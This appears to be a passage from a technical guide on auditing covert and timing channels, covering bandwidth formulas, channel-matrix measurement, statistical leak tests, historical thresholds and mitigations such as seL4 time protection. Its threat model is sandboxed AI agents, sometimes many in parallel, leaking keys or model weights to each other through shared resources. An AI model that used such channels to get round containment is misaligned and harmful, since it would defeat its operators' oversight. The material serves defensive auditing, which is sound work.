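All of these results depend on the list of symbols. An auditor who assumes that A can only delay B's reply or leave it alone may miss other possible delays. Suppose that a reply takes at least 10 milliseconds and A can add one millisecond. With two symbols, 10 and 11 milliseconds long, the capacity is about 95 bits a second. If A can add any whole number of milliseconds, Moskowitz and Miller's limit for an ever larger set of delays gives about 260 bits a second, almost three times as much. The two-symbol figure is correct for those two symbols but understates how much the resource can carry.

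### The shortcut formula

Solving for roots takes a complete scenario. Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988, which Gligor included in the 1993 US guide:

*B = b / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs)*.

*B* is the bandwidth in bits per second, and *b* is the number of bits per exchange, normally one. *T_s* is the average time the sender needs to set the variable. *T_r* is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit. *T_cs* is the time the processor takes to switch between programs, which it does at least twice per exchange.

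The formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common and take the same time to set. Like Millen's method, it also assumes that there is no noise, that no other program is running, and that synchronisation takes no time. Auditors make these last three assumptions because they want the highest rate that the channel could reach, can't know what synchronisation scheme a sender and receiver have privately agreed on, and shouldn't rely on other users to be busy.

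For the file-record table, setting takes 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading and preparing takes 12.1, and the two switches take 6 in total. The estimated bandwidth is 47.3 bits a second, less than 1% below Millen's.

Gligor's second example is less favourable to the shortcut. The receiver tries to delete a directory, which takes 180 milliseconds if it is empty. If the sender has put a file in it, the attempt fails after about three seconds. The formula gives 0.572 bits a second, because it assumes that the sender uses the slow symbol half the time. Millen's method gives 0.744, which is 30% more. (The guide prints 0.512, but the root it reports corresponds to 0.744, and capacity cannot be lower than a rate that an ordinary code already achieves.)

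Gligor found that the methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when the two symbols took similar times. The difference can become large if an operator has added a delay to only some of the operations, such as those that return an error. Gligor prefers Millen's method because it gives the maximum bandwidth and requires the analyst to write down a realistic scenario, so two parties can't reach different answers by assuming different preparation steps without stating them.

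An auditor should time the fastest operations that can drive the channel. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists two times for an operation that changes the size of a file: 0.4 milliseconds to expand it and 420 milliseconds to shrink it. Only shrinking changes the count of free disk blocks, so an auditor who used the faster time for a channel based on that count would greatly overestimate its bandwidth. Gligor recommends measuring the switching time on a nearly idle machine, perhaps a hundred thousand times, and taking the minimum. Memory size, caches and the initial state also affect the times, so the auditor has to record the configuration with the result.

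### Scheduling, noise and parallel senders

On a single processor core, the scheduler controls how often A and B get a turn. If A and B each need a turn for every exchange, doubling the length of a turn halves the number of exchanges per second, unless they can do more with each turn. If they run at the same time on separate cores, the switching time may disappear. Setting the switching time to zero in the file-record example raises the estimate from 47 to 66 bits a second. An estimate made on a one-core test machine may therefore be too low for a multi-core server.

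Other programs can delay the exchange or alter the shared resource between A's action and B's observation. Gligor reports that this can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but warns that the reduction depends on the machine and its load. A model service that is busy at noon may be nearly idle at night, and a sender that waits until then would regain most of the lost bandwidth.

Several channels used together can carry more information than one. If a sender can change several variables in a single turn, the time spent switching between the two programs is spread over those variables, which Shieh calls serial aggregation. In parallel aggregation, one operation changes or reveals several variables at once. The combined rate then cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates, and may be well below it. Shieh describes a Unix operation that checks three variables in order and stops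 at the first failure. Its result has four possible values (failure at the first, second or third check, or success), so it carries two bits, not three. With *N* such variables, the result carries log₂(*N* + 1) bits.

A single variable can also carry several bits per exchange. Some systems number new processes consecutively, so a receiver can count how many the sender has started. Sending *n* bits this way may take up to 2ⁿ − 1 increments, so adding bits eventually lowers the rate. If the fixed overhead of an exchange takes as long as 50 increments, then by Shieh's equation the best choice is four or five bits, which triples the rate compared with one bit. If it takes as long as 500, the best choice is seven bits, and the rate rises more than fivefold. An auditor who sets *b* to one would therefore underestimate the bandwidth in these cases.

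If a hundred AI agents run on shared machines and use separate resources that don't interfere with one another, the rates of their channels add up. If they all load the same disk, they share one channel, and the auditor shouldn't multiply its rate by a hundred. But the group may be able to produce more distinguishable levels of load than one agent can, in which case the model of that channel needs more symbols.

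Some channels, which Gligor calls transient, can carry only a limited total number of bits. In the package server example, a package fetched by either sandbox stays in the cache, and B can't check for it without fetching it. If the server never discards anything, B can learn at most once per package whether A has used it. A list of 10,000 permitted packages therefore provides about 10,000 bits in total, however fast the server is. That would be enough for a few dozen cryptographic keys but far too little for model weights. For transient channels, the auditor should report the total as well as the rate.

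### The channel matrix

A calculated bandwidth is accurate only if its list of symbols and times is correct, and modern processors do things that their manuals don't describe. A tester can instead measure the channel by running a program that sends known inputs and recording what a receiver observes. The **channel matrix** gives, for each input, the proportion of trials that produced each output. If every input produces the same distribution of outputs, the receiver learns nothing.

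Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, built such matrices for seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof that rules out storage channels but not timing channels. Their sender displaced a chosen number of the receiver's entries from the processor cache. The receiver then counted how many entries it could access in a fixed time, and the count fell as more entries were displaced. The matrix for one Samsung processor had 32,768 inputs and 45,000 outputs, with 1,000 trials per input.

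The Arimoto–Blahut algorithm, which adjusts the frequencies of the inputs step by step until the mutual information stops rising, gave a capacity of 7 bits per observation. Each observation took three turns of one millisecond, so there were 333 observations a second, and the bandwidth was about 2,300 bits a second. The software is available for download from Trustworthy Systems' *Channel Matrix Construction and Analysis Tools*.

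Testers often estimate the mutual information for equally common inputs instead of searching for the input frequencies that maximize it. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) did this for a channel in which the sender made one of three requests to the kernel or stayed idle, and the receiver counted cache misses. Four inputs could carry at most 2 bits per exchange. The estimate was 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. The researchers noted that a better encoding could increase this rate, and using the inputs in other proportions might too.

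A simple way to estimate mutual information is to sort the measured times into bins. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) uses the formula

*I(S;T) = Σ p(s,b) log₂ [ p(s,b) / (p(s) p(b)) ]*.

*S* is the secret and *T* the time. *p(s,b)* is the proportion of all trials in which the secret was *s* and the time fell in bin *b*, *p(s)* is the proportion in which the secret was *s*, and *p(b)* is the proportion in which the time fell in bin *b*. The sum runs over all combinations of *s* and *b*. If the secret and the binned time are independent, *p(s,b)* equals *p(s)p(b)*, so every logarithm is zero. Unlike a comparison of averages, the formula can detect a secret that makes the times more variable without changing their mean.

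Binning the times discards their order, because the formula treats adjacent bins no differently from distant ones. Ge and colleagues worried that this could hide a leak, so they estimated a smooth curve for the distribution of times under each input and calculated the mutual information from the curves.

### Leakage that comes from the sampling

Even a channel that carries nothing appears to leak in a finite sample, because two sets of measurements from the same distribution never match exactly. For binned data, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the average excess as approximately

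*(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n*,

where *r* is the number of secrets, *s* the number of bins and *n* the number of trials. The result is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. With two secrets, 50 bins and 1,000 trials, the excess is about 0.035 bits per observation. At 1,000 observations a second, a tester would report a channel of 35 bits a second that doesn't exist. A hundred times as many trials would reduce it to 0.35.

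The tester can subtract this amount from the estimate. Another remedy is shuffling, which doesn't rely on an approximate formula. The tester randomly reassigns the observed times to the secrets, which destroys any real connection between them, and recalculates the mutual information. Ge and colleagues did this 100 times to find the range of values that a channel with no leakage would produce.

After the researchers gave each party its own copy of the kernel, the estimate fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006. The upper end of the range for no leakage was 0.0001, so by their own test a leak remained. They still called the channel "closed or negligible", a label they applied to anything under a thousandth of a bit. At 500 exchanges a second, 0.0006 bits per exchange is 0.3 bits a second. That rate may well be acceptable, but this is a judgement about size, and an audit should not report it as a finding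 of zero.

Cock and colleagues used a similar test after dividing the Samsung processor's cache between the two parties. The matrix no longer showed a visible pattern, but the calculated rate was 27 bits a second. They averaged the distributions for all inputs and generated 1,000 artificial matrices from the average. None of these appeared to carry more than 15 bits a second, so the measured rate of 27 was strong evidence of a real channel. The result took about 200 hours of observation. They estimated that detecting a channel of 10 bits a second on this setup would need 32,000 trials per input.

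Subtracting the average of the shuffled results works well if there is no leak, but is only a rule of thumb if there is one. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in quantum computing services, acknowledges this and adds a more cautious estimate. The tester fits a model that predicts the secret from the time, then tries it on fresh data. The mutual information is at least *H(S)* plus the average of log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the true secret. If there are two equally likely secrets, *H(S)* is 1 bit, and an average of −0.9 would indicate a leak of at least 0.1 bits per observation. A poor model makes the estimate too low. Overfitting can't inflate it, though sampling error in the average can.

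### Testing whether two timings differ

If there are only two cases to compare, such as A fetching a package or doing nothing, the tester can first check whether B's times differ between them. A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that they don't and rejects it if the observed difference is larger than chance would likely produce. The tester chooses a limit α, often 5%, on the probability of a false alarm. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference, depends on the size of the difference and the number of measurements.

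The t-test compares averages and assumes that the times follow a bell curve, which software timings often don't. A program may be fast most of the time and occasionally very slow, and a secret may affect only the slow cases. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It resamples the data many times to find how large a difference would arise by chance.

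It also accounts for measurements that depend on one another, such as when one run leaves data in a cache that speeds up the next. Ignoring this dependence makes the data look more precise than they are. An earlier tool reported a side channel in mbedTLS, an encryption library, but the researchers couldn't find one in the code. Dunsche and colleagues found a strong correlation between measurements, which probably explains the false alarm.

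With enough measurements, an ordinary test will flag a difference of any size, even one caused by the measuring equipment. SILENT therefore lets the tester set a negligible difference Δ in advance. The test raises an alarm at the rate α if the true difference is exactly Δ, and hardly ever does if it is smaller. The choice of Δ can decide whether a leak is reported. For example, a known leak in software for the encryption method Kyber is about 20 clock cycles. The test did not flag it when Δ was 100 nanoseconds, which some researchers consider the smallest difference anyone can exploit remotely, but did under a stricter threshold based on the view that even one cycle can be detected over a local network.

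A few initial measurements also let the tester estimate how many more are needed to detect a leak of a given size. This helps when testing a rented model service, where each request costs money and too many may get the tester blocked.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. The package server example left eight potential channels. If an auditor tests each at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Dividing the rate for each test by eight limits the overall chance to 5%, but the tests then need more data.

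A significant difference isn't yet a rate, but it does imply a minimum amount of information. For two secrets with probabilities *p* and *q*, *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) uses the inequality

*I ≥ (2 / ln 2) · p · q · D²*.

*D* is the total variation distance, the most that switching from one secret to the other can change the probability of any set of observations. If the secrets are equally likely and the best possible guess from one observation is right 60% of the time, *D* is 0.2, and each observation carries at least 0.029 bits. At 1,000 independent observations a second, each with a new symbol, the channel would carry at least 29 bits a second. If one secret is very rare, *p · q* is small, and so is the guaranteed leakage.

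### Upper and lower bounds

The capacity that an auditor calculates with Millen's method is an upper bound for the modeled channel, because no code can send information faster using those symbols with those durations. The bound does not account for symbols that the auditor left out of the model. A demonstrated transmission is a lower bound for the real channel, because the machine has carried information at that rate and a better sender or receiver might achieve a higher one.

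A channel's real capacity should lie between the measured rate and the calculated maximum if the model is complete. If a measured rate exceeds that maximum, the model is wrong. Shieh measured rates on Trusted Xenix that were below the estimated maximum, and attributed the difference to noise and other users' load. Filling some resources slowed the machine so much that no information could get through within a second. In those cases, he considered it sufficient to time how long the operation took to return its error and derive an upper bound from that.

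An estimate from a channel matrix is strictly neither an upper nor a lower bound on bandwidth. It can exceed any rate demonstrated with a working code, because capacity assumes the best code, and sampling error can make it too high. It also describes only the sender and receiver in the experiment. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* shows a case where bandwidth can be estimated more directly.

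That 2026 paper covers secrets that AI-generated text might reveal. If there are *m* equally likely secrets and an auditor can calculate each one's exact probability given the output, the leakage equals log₂ *m* minus the average remaining entropy. With 1,024 secrets and 7 bits of uncertainty left on average, 3 bits have leaked. The paper compares this estimate with a theoretical upper bound and notes that a successful attack would have established only a lower bound on the leakage. The method needs the true probabilities, which an auditor can calculate for a known random procedure but seldom for a processor cache.

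Another of Cock and colleagues' experiments shows how much the measured bandwidth depends on the receiver. On a Texas Instruments processor with a divided cache, they measured a residual channel of 5 bits a second. When they had the receiver count processor cycles in one of its loops, the rate on the same machine rose to 2,900 bits a second. A variation of a few cycles determined whether the loop stopped at once or ran one more time, so a signal that had been almost lost in the noise became easy to read. The cache was divided in the same way for both measurements, so the figure of 5 bits a second applied only to the first receiver.

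## How much leakage is too much?

Once an auditor has measured a channel's rate, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The US Department of Defense set the best-known thresholds in 1985, for computers that held information at several levels of secrecy. Current standards leave the threshold to the operator.

### The thresholds of 1985

The thresholds appear in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria:

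| Bandwidth | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits a second | "High", and a system with several secrecy levels should not contain such a channel |
| 1 to 100 bits a second | Tolerable where removing the channel would slow the system too much, but the system should be able to record its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should still be able to record its use |
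| Below 0.1 bits a second | No action |

Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits a second, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally output it. The threshold of 1 bit a second was a compromise, because many slow channels were deeply ingrained in system design and narrowing them would slow the machine for legitimate users. Recording a channel's use doesn't slow the machine, and it lets administrators detect a significant leak and respond, so the department set the threshold for recording lower, at 1 bit in 10 seconds.

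The argument based on terminals is outdated. If the threshold were based on a 100-megabit network card instead, a channel would count as "high" only if it could copy a terabyte in less than a day. Gligor found that no specific policy justified the two lower thresholds either.

The thresholds were only guidance, but the criteria required covert channel analysis for the three highest classes. For class B2, developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels, determine the maximum bandwidth of each, and document the trade-offs of restricting them. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods. The system also had to be able to record events that might indicate the use of a storage channel, but nobody had to turn the recording on.

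Developers could assess each channel separately, because neither the requirements nor the guidance called for assessing channels in combination. A system with fifty channels of 0.9 bits a second each would have met the guidance for each channel, although together they might carry up to 45 bits a second.

The department could not demand zero leakage. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate these channels. In one of their examples, an ordinary program calls a secret payroll program to calculate wages from the hours worked, then resets the hours. It has to wait for an acknowledgement, or it might reset them too early, but the payroll program can leak information by varying when it sends that acknowledgement.

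Other researchers had proposed sending an empty reply immediately and keeping old versions of the hours for the payroll program to read. This closes the channel, but the system eventually has to delete old versions, perhaps before the payroll program has read them. The ordinary program also never receives confirmation that its request arrived.

### Current standards

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, still includes covert channel analysis, as control SC-31. Under this control, an organisation identifies possible storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Under three optional enhancements, it can also test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reduce their bandwidth to values it chooses, or measure that bandwidth in the system's operational environment.

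NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and for privacy. None of these includes SC-31, so an organisation can implement the whole high-impact baseline without looking for a covert channel. NIST does consider the analysis worthwhile where information could cross between security domains, for example in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. A server that holds valuable model weights and answers requests from the internet is similar.

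NIST is adapting its controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). One published draft, the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that organisations using predictive AI have already implemented the moderate baseline. That baseline doesn't include SC-31, so the combined controls would include covert channel analysis only if the overlay added it.

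The Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the 1985 criteria, also has no universal threshold. Its catalogue contains requirements to limit, partly eliminate, completely eliminate or monitor "illicit information flows". Where a requirement involves a maximum capacity, whoever writes the product's security specification fills in the number. Until version 3.1, published in 2006, the scheme required a separate covert channel analysis at the top three of its seven assurance levels. Version 3.1 left the subject to general vulnerability analysis.

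### Size and time

The time needed to leak an asset is its size divided by the rate. The table applies the three thresholds of 1985 to a cryptographic key, a page of 3,000 characters and a one-terabyte file of model weights:

| Asset | Size in bits | At 100 bits a second | At 1 bit a second | At 0.1 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Page of text | 24,000 | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days |
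| Model weights | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

No single threshold suits all three. A channel at the cutoff for "high" is almost useless for stealing the weights, but one at 0.1 bits a second could leak 33 keys a day.

The figures for weights are less reassuring if many senders work in parallel. If 1,000 senders each have a separate channel of 100 bits a second, the file takes about 2.5 years. With 10,000 senders, it takes about three months. Compressing the weights first would shorten these times further.

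An operator can also calculate a leakage limit from how long an asset has to stay secret. The terabyte stays safe for ten years only if all the channels together carry less than about 25,000 bits a second. For a key that the operator replaces every eight hours, the limit is about 0.009 bits a second. If the key stays in use for 90 days, the limit falls to one bit every 8.4 hours. Replacing keys more often therefore lets the operator tolerate a faster channel, provided that old keys are worthless and no longer decrypt stored data.

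Gligor made a similar comparison in 1993. His first example is a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits, and has a channel that carries 10,000 bits a second. A sender could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered this threat negligible, partly because administrators would probably notice a channel that operated for so long. In his second example, the system generates 64-bit keys that last eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second.

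The satellite example assumes all the images are about equally valuable. If one image matters more than the rest, a sender who can recognise it needs only three and a half minutes to send it. The auditor should therefore use the size of the smallest part worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the whole collection.

Gligor also considered who could receive the information. He thought 1,000 to 10,000 bits a second might be acceptable in a system that handled only Top Secret and Secret information and could not leak anything below the Secret level. The same rate might be unacceptable if Top Secret information could reach people with no clearance. Channels with similar rates can also differ in how easy they are to use and how likely administrators are to detect them.

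### Short messages

Capacity can be misleading when the secret is short, because it describes the rate a channel can sustain over an ever longer time. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes

*1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1* ticks.

The average rate is *n* / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the capacity is zero. But the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 40 bits take 35 years. The channel is too slow to steal a 256-bit key, but it could easily reveal which of 16 options somebody chose.

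Another of their examples carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero. The package cache described earlier has zero capacity too, since it can reveal only a limited total amount of information.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a **small message criterion**, which defines the leakage an operator will tolerate by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the fidelity with which it arrives. An operator might decide, for example, that no channel may leak a 256-bit key within eight hours with at least 98% of its bits correct.

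The required fidelity depends on the asset. If up to three bits of a stolen 256-bit key are wrong and the receiver doesn't know which, there are about 2.8 million possible keys, which a computer can try quickly. If 26 bits are wrong, there are more than 10³⁵, far too many to try. A page of text can remain readable with many more errors. The auditor should assess fidelity after any error correction, and include the time needed to send the extra bits for that correction when estimating how long the leak would take.

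The criterion is a framework and doesn't include recommended numbers. Moskowitz and Kang expected operators to tighten it for more sensitive messages and to use it alongside capacity, which is still the right measure for long files.

### Weights and insights

The research organisation RAND published five security levels for model weights in 2024. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, they range from protection against attackers with few resources and little skill (SL1) to protection against expert nation states (SL5). Because the levels classify security by attacker, an auditor still has to translate a level into an acceptable leakage rate for each asset.

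*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) proposes requirements for the highest security level. Under one control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, operators keep the weights in an isolated enclave whose hardware limits the rate of outgoing traffic. They set the limit according to the model's size and the threats they expect, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Otherwise, operators need other controls.

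A leakage limit designed to protect model weights does little to protect a technique that can be described on one page. At 25,000 bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about ten years to leak, while a page of text would take about one second.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to such techniques and the know-how behind them. They report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen insight could save a competitor years of work. Insights are often compact and exist in code, documents and people's memories, so they can leak through routes as slow as a conversation or a visible screen.

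The researchers define five separate levels for insights, which add measures to those for weights. An organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it considers the weights a likelier target. To reach higher levels for insights, it would mainly have to divide its information so that fewer machines hold each insight and fewer people know all the information.

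The experts consulted thought that attackers of every ability could obtain insights through people, which limits what covert channel analysis can achieve. An operator gains little by narrowing a disk channel to a tenth of a bit per second if hundreds of employees could describe the same technique to an outsider. The channel matters more if only an AI agent knows the technique and the agent is in a sandbox with no permitted way to communicate with anyone outside.

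### What to record for each channel

An audit report should record the asset at risk, the leakage rate, the measurement conditions, and the decision. Gligor adds the shared variable, the operations that change or reveal it, and whether the channel is real or only potential. He left the acceptable rate to accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use in a particular setting. In an AI company, whoever is responsible for the asset would set that rate, since the auditor can measure a channel but may not know what its contents are worth.

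An entry for the two sandboxes in the earlier example might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Channel | From A to B through the shared resolver. A changes its stored answers by looking up names, and B detects this from the time its own lookups take. Confirmed by testing |
| Asset | A 256-bit key that A's project replaces every eight hours |
| Rate | 0.4 bits a second measured, 2 bits a second calculated maximum. No limit on the total, because stored answers expire and A can use the same names again |
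| Time to leak | 11 minutes at the measured rate, 2 minutes at the maximum |
| Conditions | Two sandboxes on an otherwise idle host, with the hardware, software versions, test programs and date |
| Decision | Unacceptable, because the limit for this key is 0.009 bits a second. The key's owner has approved separate resolvers, and the auditor will measure again after the change |

The second measurement is necessary because a remedy may not work as designed. The 1985 criteria also required developers to test the methods they used to reduce bandwidth. The operator should review the decision if any of the conditions or the asset changes. For example, if separate resolvers reduce the rate to 0.005 bits a second, the channel is acceptable for a key that lasts eight hours. The same channel would become unacceptable if the project started keeping its keys for 90 days.

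## How are channels closed or narrowed?

The separate resolvers in the sample entry remove the resource that A and B share. This is the strongest remedy, but it can be expensive, and some resources are impossible to duplicate. An operator can instead divide a resource between its users, make it behave the same way whatever A does, or limit how much B can learn from it.

### Removing the shared resource

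If A and B use different resolvers, A's lookups can't change the answers stored in B's, no matter how precisely B measures or how long it waits. Gligor also counts removing a feature as elimination. For example, an operator could deal with Lampson's bill by ending charges based on use and setting the same fixed limits on computing time for everyone. Other features have to stay because too many programs rely on them, such as Unix's refusal to delete a directory that isn't empty.

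The main cost of using separate servers is idle equipment. If two projects each need ten servers at their busiest, but never more than twelve between them, the operator needs to buy twenty separate servers instead of twelve shared ones. The separation must also cover everything behind the servers. Two sandboxes on different hosts may still use the same storage, network switch or model service, and each of these needs its own row in the matrix.

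### Dividing the resource

An operator who can't afford two disks can give A and B fixed shares of one, so that neither can signal the other by filling the disk. According to Gligor, dividing memory this way may slow a system down considerably, because some shares are unused while others are full. Other divisions, such as giving each secrecy level its own set of names for message queues, hardly slow the system at all.

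Programs can take turns using a bus, the set of wires that connects processors to memory, though they can't each have a share of it. Gligor describes a mode in which a machine's processors run programs at the same time only if the programs have the same secrecy level. If all the waiting programs have different levels, every processor but one is idle. On a host with eight cores and eight projects, this could leave seven cores unused.

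Projects that take turns on the same processor can also leak information to each other. Project A's work displaces some of project B's data from the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. On B's next turn, the missing data slows it down, so timing B's work reveals something about what A did. The system therefore has to reset the cache and similar hardware whenever it switches between projects.

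### Time protection

Ge and colleagues combined division and resetting in a design called time protection, which they built into the seL4 kernel. They argue that an operating system should routinely separate programs in time, just as it already stops them from reading one another's memory. The protection doesn't depend on programs cooperating, so it also applies to code written to leak information.

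The design divides large caches by **page colouring**. The address of a piece of data determines which group of slots in the cache it can occupy. Operating systems hand out memory in pages, typically of 4 kibibytes (KiB), and pages that compete for the same slots have the same colour. If A gets only pages of some colours and B only pages of others, neither can displace the other's data. The number of colours is

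*S / (wP)*,

where *S* is the size of the cache, *P* the size of a page and *w* the number of slots in each group. The Intel processor in the experiments has a second-level cache of 256 KiB with eight slots per group, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its first-level data cache has only 32 KiB and also eight slots per group, which gives one colour, so the system can't divide it and has to clear it at each switch.

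Ge and colleagues set five requirements:

- Clear the caches and similar state inside a processor core when it switches between projects.
- Give each project its own copy of the kernel.
- Make access to any remaining shared kernel data independent of what earlier programs did.
- Make every clearing take the same time.
- Prevent one project's interrupts, the signals by which devices and timers demand attention, from arriving during another's turn.

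The fourth requirement exists because clearing a cache creates its own channel. The processor must first write modified data back to memory, so the switch takes longer if A has modified more. On an Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per observation. The kernel now waits until a fixed time has passed since the end of A's turn, about 60 microseconds on both processors tested. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets this time for each project, and it must be at least as long as the slowest possible clearing.

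The fifth requirement prevents A from setting a timer to go off while B is running. In the test, B normally ran for 10 milliseconds without a break. If A had set a timer, an interrupt cut B's run short, which B could detect using its own clock.

The table shows some of the measured leakage, in thousandths of a bit per observation. The last column is the upper end of the range measured on shuffled data, so a protected value above it indicates a remaining leak.

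| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Limit for no leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Store of recent address translations, Intel | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Time to clear the cache, Arm | 1,400 | 210 | 237 |

The second-level cache on the Intel processor still leaks. At 500 observations a second, 0.05 bits per observation would be 25 bits a second. Ge and colleagues attribute most of this leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and keeps a record the kernel can't clear. Switching it off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits, still above that test's limit of 0.0041. The Arm result in the last row passes the test, but an auditor shouldn't count that channel as closed, because the measurement was too noisy to reveal a leak of a fifth of a bit.

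The researchers also reproduced a known attack in which a program on one core recovers a decryption key from a program on another core by monitoring the cache they share. With page colouring, the attacking program no longer detected any of the other program's activity.

The protection has a fairly small effect on performance. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on both the Intel and Arm processors, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, compared with less than 2 microseconds without protection. Clearing all the caches took 271 microseconds on the Intel processor and 414 on the Arm. Giving a program only half the cache slowed most of the benchmark programs by less than 2%, though one slowed by 6.5% on the Arm processor. Some programs ran faster alongside a hostile program, because it could no longer displace their data.

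These figures don't carry over directly to an AI company's hosts. For a public cloud, Ge and colleagues tried to stop only side channels, because customers with internet access don't need covert channels. A sandbox without internet access is closer to their other scenario, in which a program that handles secrets tries to pass them on. For that scenario, they had to assume that only one project runs at a time, even on a machine with many cores. Programs on different cores can signal through the memory bus, and Intel's limits on each core's share of it are too approximate to prevent this. The assumption doesn't hold for an operator who runs a hundred sandboxes at once on one host.

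The researchers ultimately aim to prove that timing channels are absent. seL4 already had a proof that excludes storage channels, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes time protection in a form that connects to that proof. The approach turns a question about time into one about storage, because how long B's work takes depends on the contents of caches and similar hardware. If A can't influence any of the state that B's speed depends on, and every switch ends at a fixed time, then B's timings can't contain any information from A.

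Such a proof applies to a real processor only if the processor matches the model. According to the 2023 paper, existing hardware lacked the mechanisms to remove the channels fully, even under the strictest policy, complete separation. The Intel processor, for instance, had no usable instruction for clearing only the first-level caches. The kernel instead had to push out the old contents by reading a block of data and following a long chain of jumps, which took about 25 microseconds and relied on undocumented behaviour. Ge and colleagues expected dedicated instructions to take well under one microsecond and thought manufacturers could easily add them.

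### Making behaviour constant

Where A and B must share a service, the service can behave the same way whatever the secret is. For software, this means constant-time code, which Vasilikos, Riis Nielson and colleagues define in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* as code in which no branch, memory address or instruction of variable duration depends on a secret. The rule suits encryption software, which is short and does similar work for every key. It's much harder to apply to a whole model service, where the length of a reply depends on the prompt. Encryption software can also use **blinding**, which randomises the data before the calculation so that the calculation time no longer depends on the original input.

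For messages, constant behaviour means a fixed size and a fixed interval. If replies vary between 1 and 1,000 characters and average 200, padding all of them to 1,000 hides the length but multiplies the traffic by five. Padding to the nearest of 250, 500 or 1,000 characters costs less, but each reply can then reveal up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An average can also hide a serious leak. If only one customer in a thousand ever receives a 1,000-character reply, the size of that reply identifies the customer. (Measured results for chat traffic and prefix caches come in the next section.)

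A fixed interval works only if a message goes out at every interval, so the sender needs dummy messages when it has nothing to send. The interval also has to be long enough for the slowest reply. If most replies take 50 milliseconds and the slowest takes two seconds, every customer waits two seconds.

*Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (Ford, 2012) proposes tracking where timing needs to be controlled. Each file, message or process carries one label for the information in its contents and another for the information in its timing. Deterministic execution helps control timing leaks by making a program's results independent of how fast it ran, and a pacing queue then releases the results on a schedule. StopWatch, a less drastic system, runs three copies of a service and releases each reply at the median of the copies' times. Ge and colleagues describe it as effective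 but very slow.

### Predicting the schedule

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way of limiting timing leaks without making every user wait as long as the slowest case. A component called a mitigator is placed between a service and its users. It releases replies on a schedule it predicts, and moves to a slower schedule whenever a prediction fails.

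A simplified version shows why this limits the leakage. Suppose the mitigator starts by releasing one reply every 10 milliseconds. If no reply is ready in time, it leaves the slot empty and doubles the interval. B could have predicted the times of the replies that arrive on schedule, so B learns something only from the empty slots.

The first miss can happen after 10 milliseconds at the earliest, the second after 30, and the *k*-th after 10 × (2ᵏ − 1), so at most 23 misses can occur in a day. A day contains no more than 8.64 million slots, so the position of each miss conveys at most log₂ 8,640,000, or about 23 bits. The daily total is therefore at most 23 × 23, or roughly 530 bits. Over ten years, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 1,200 bits, because misses become rarer over time.

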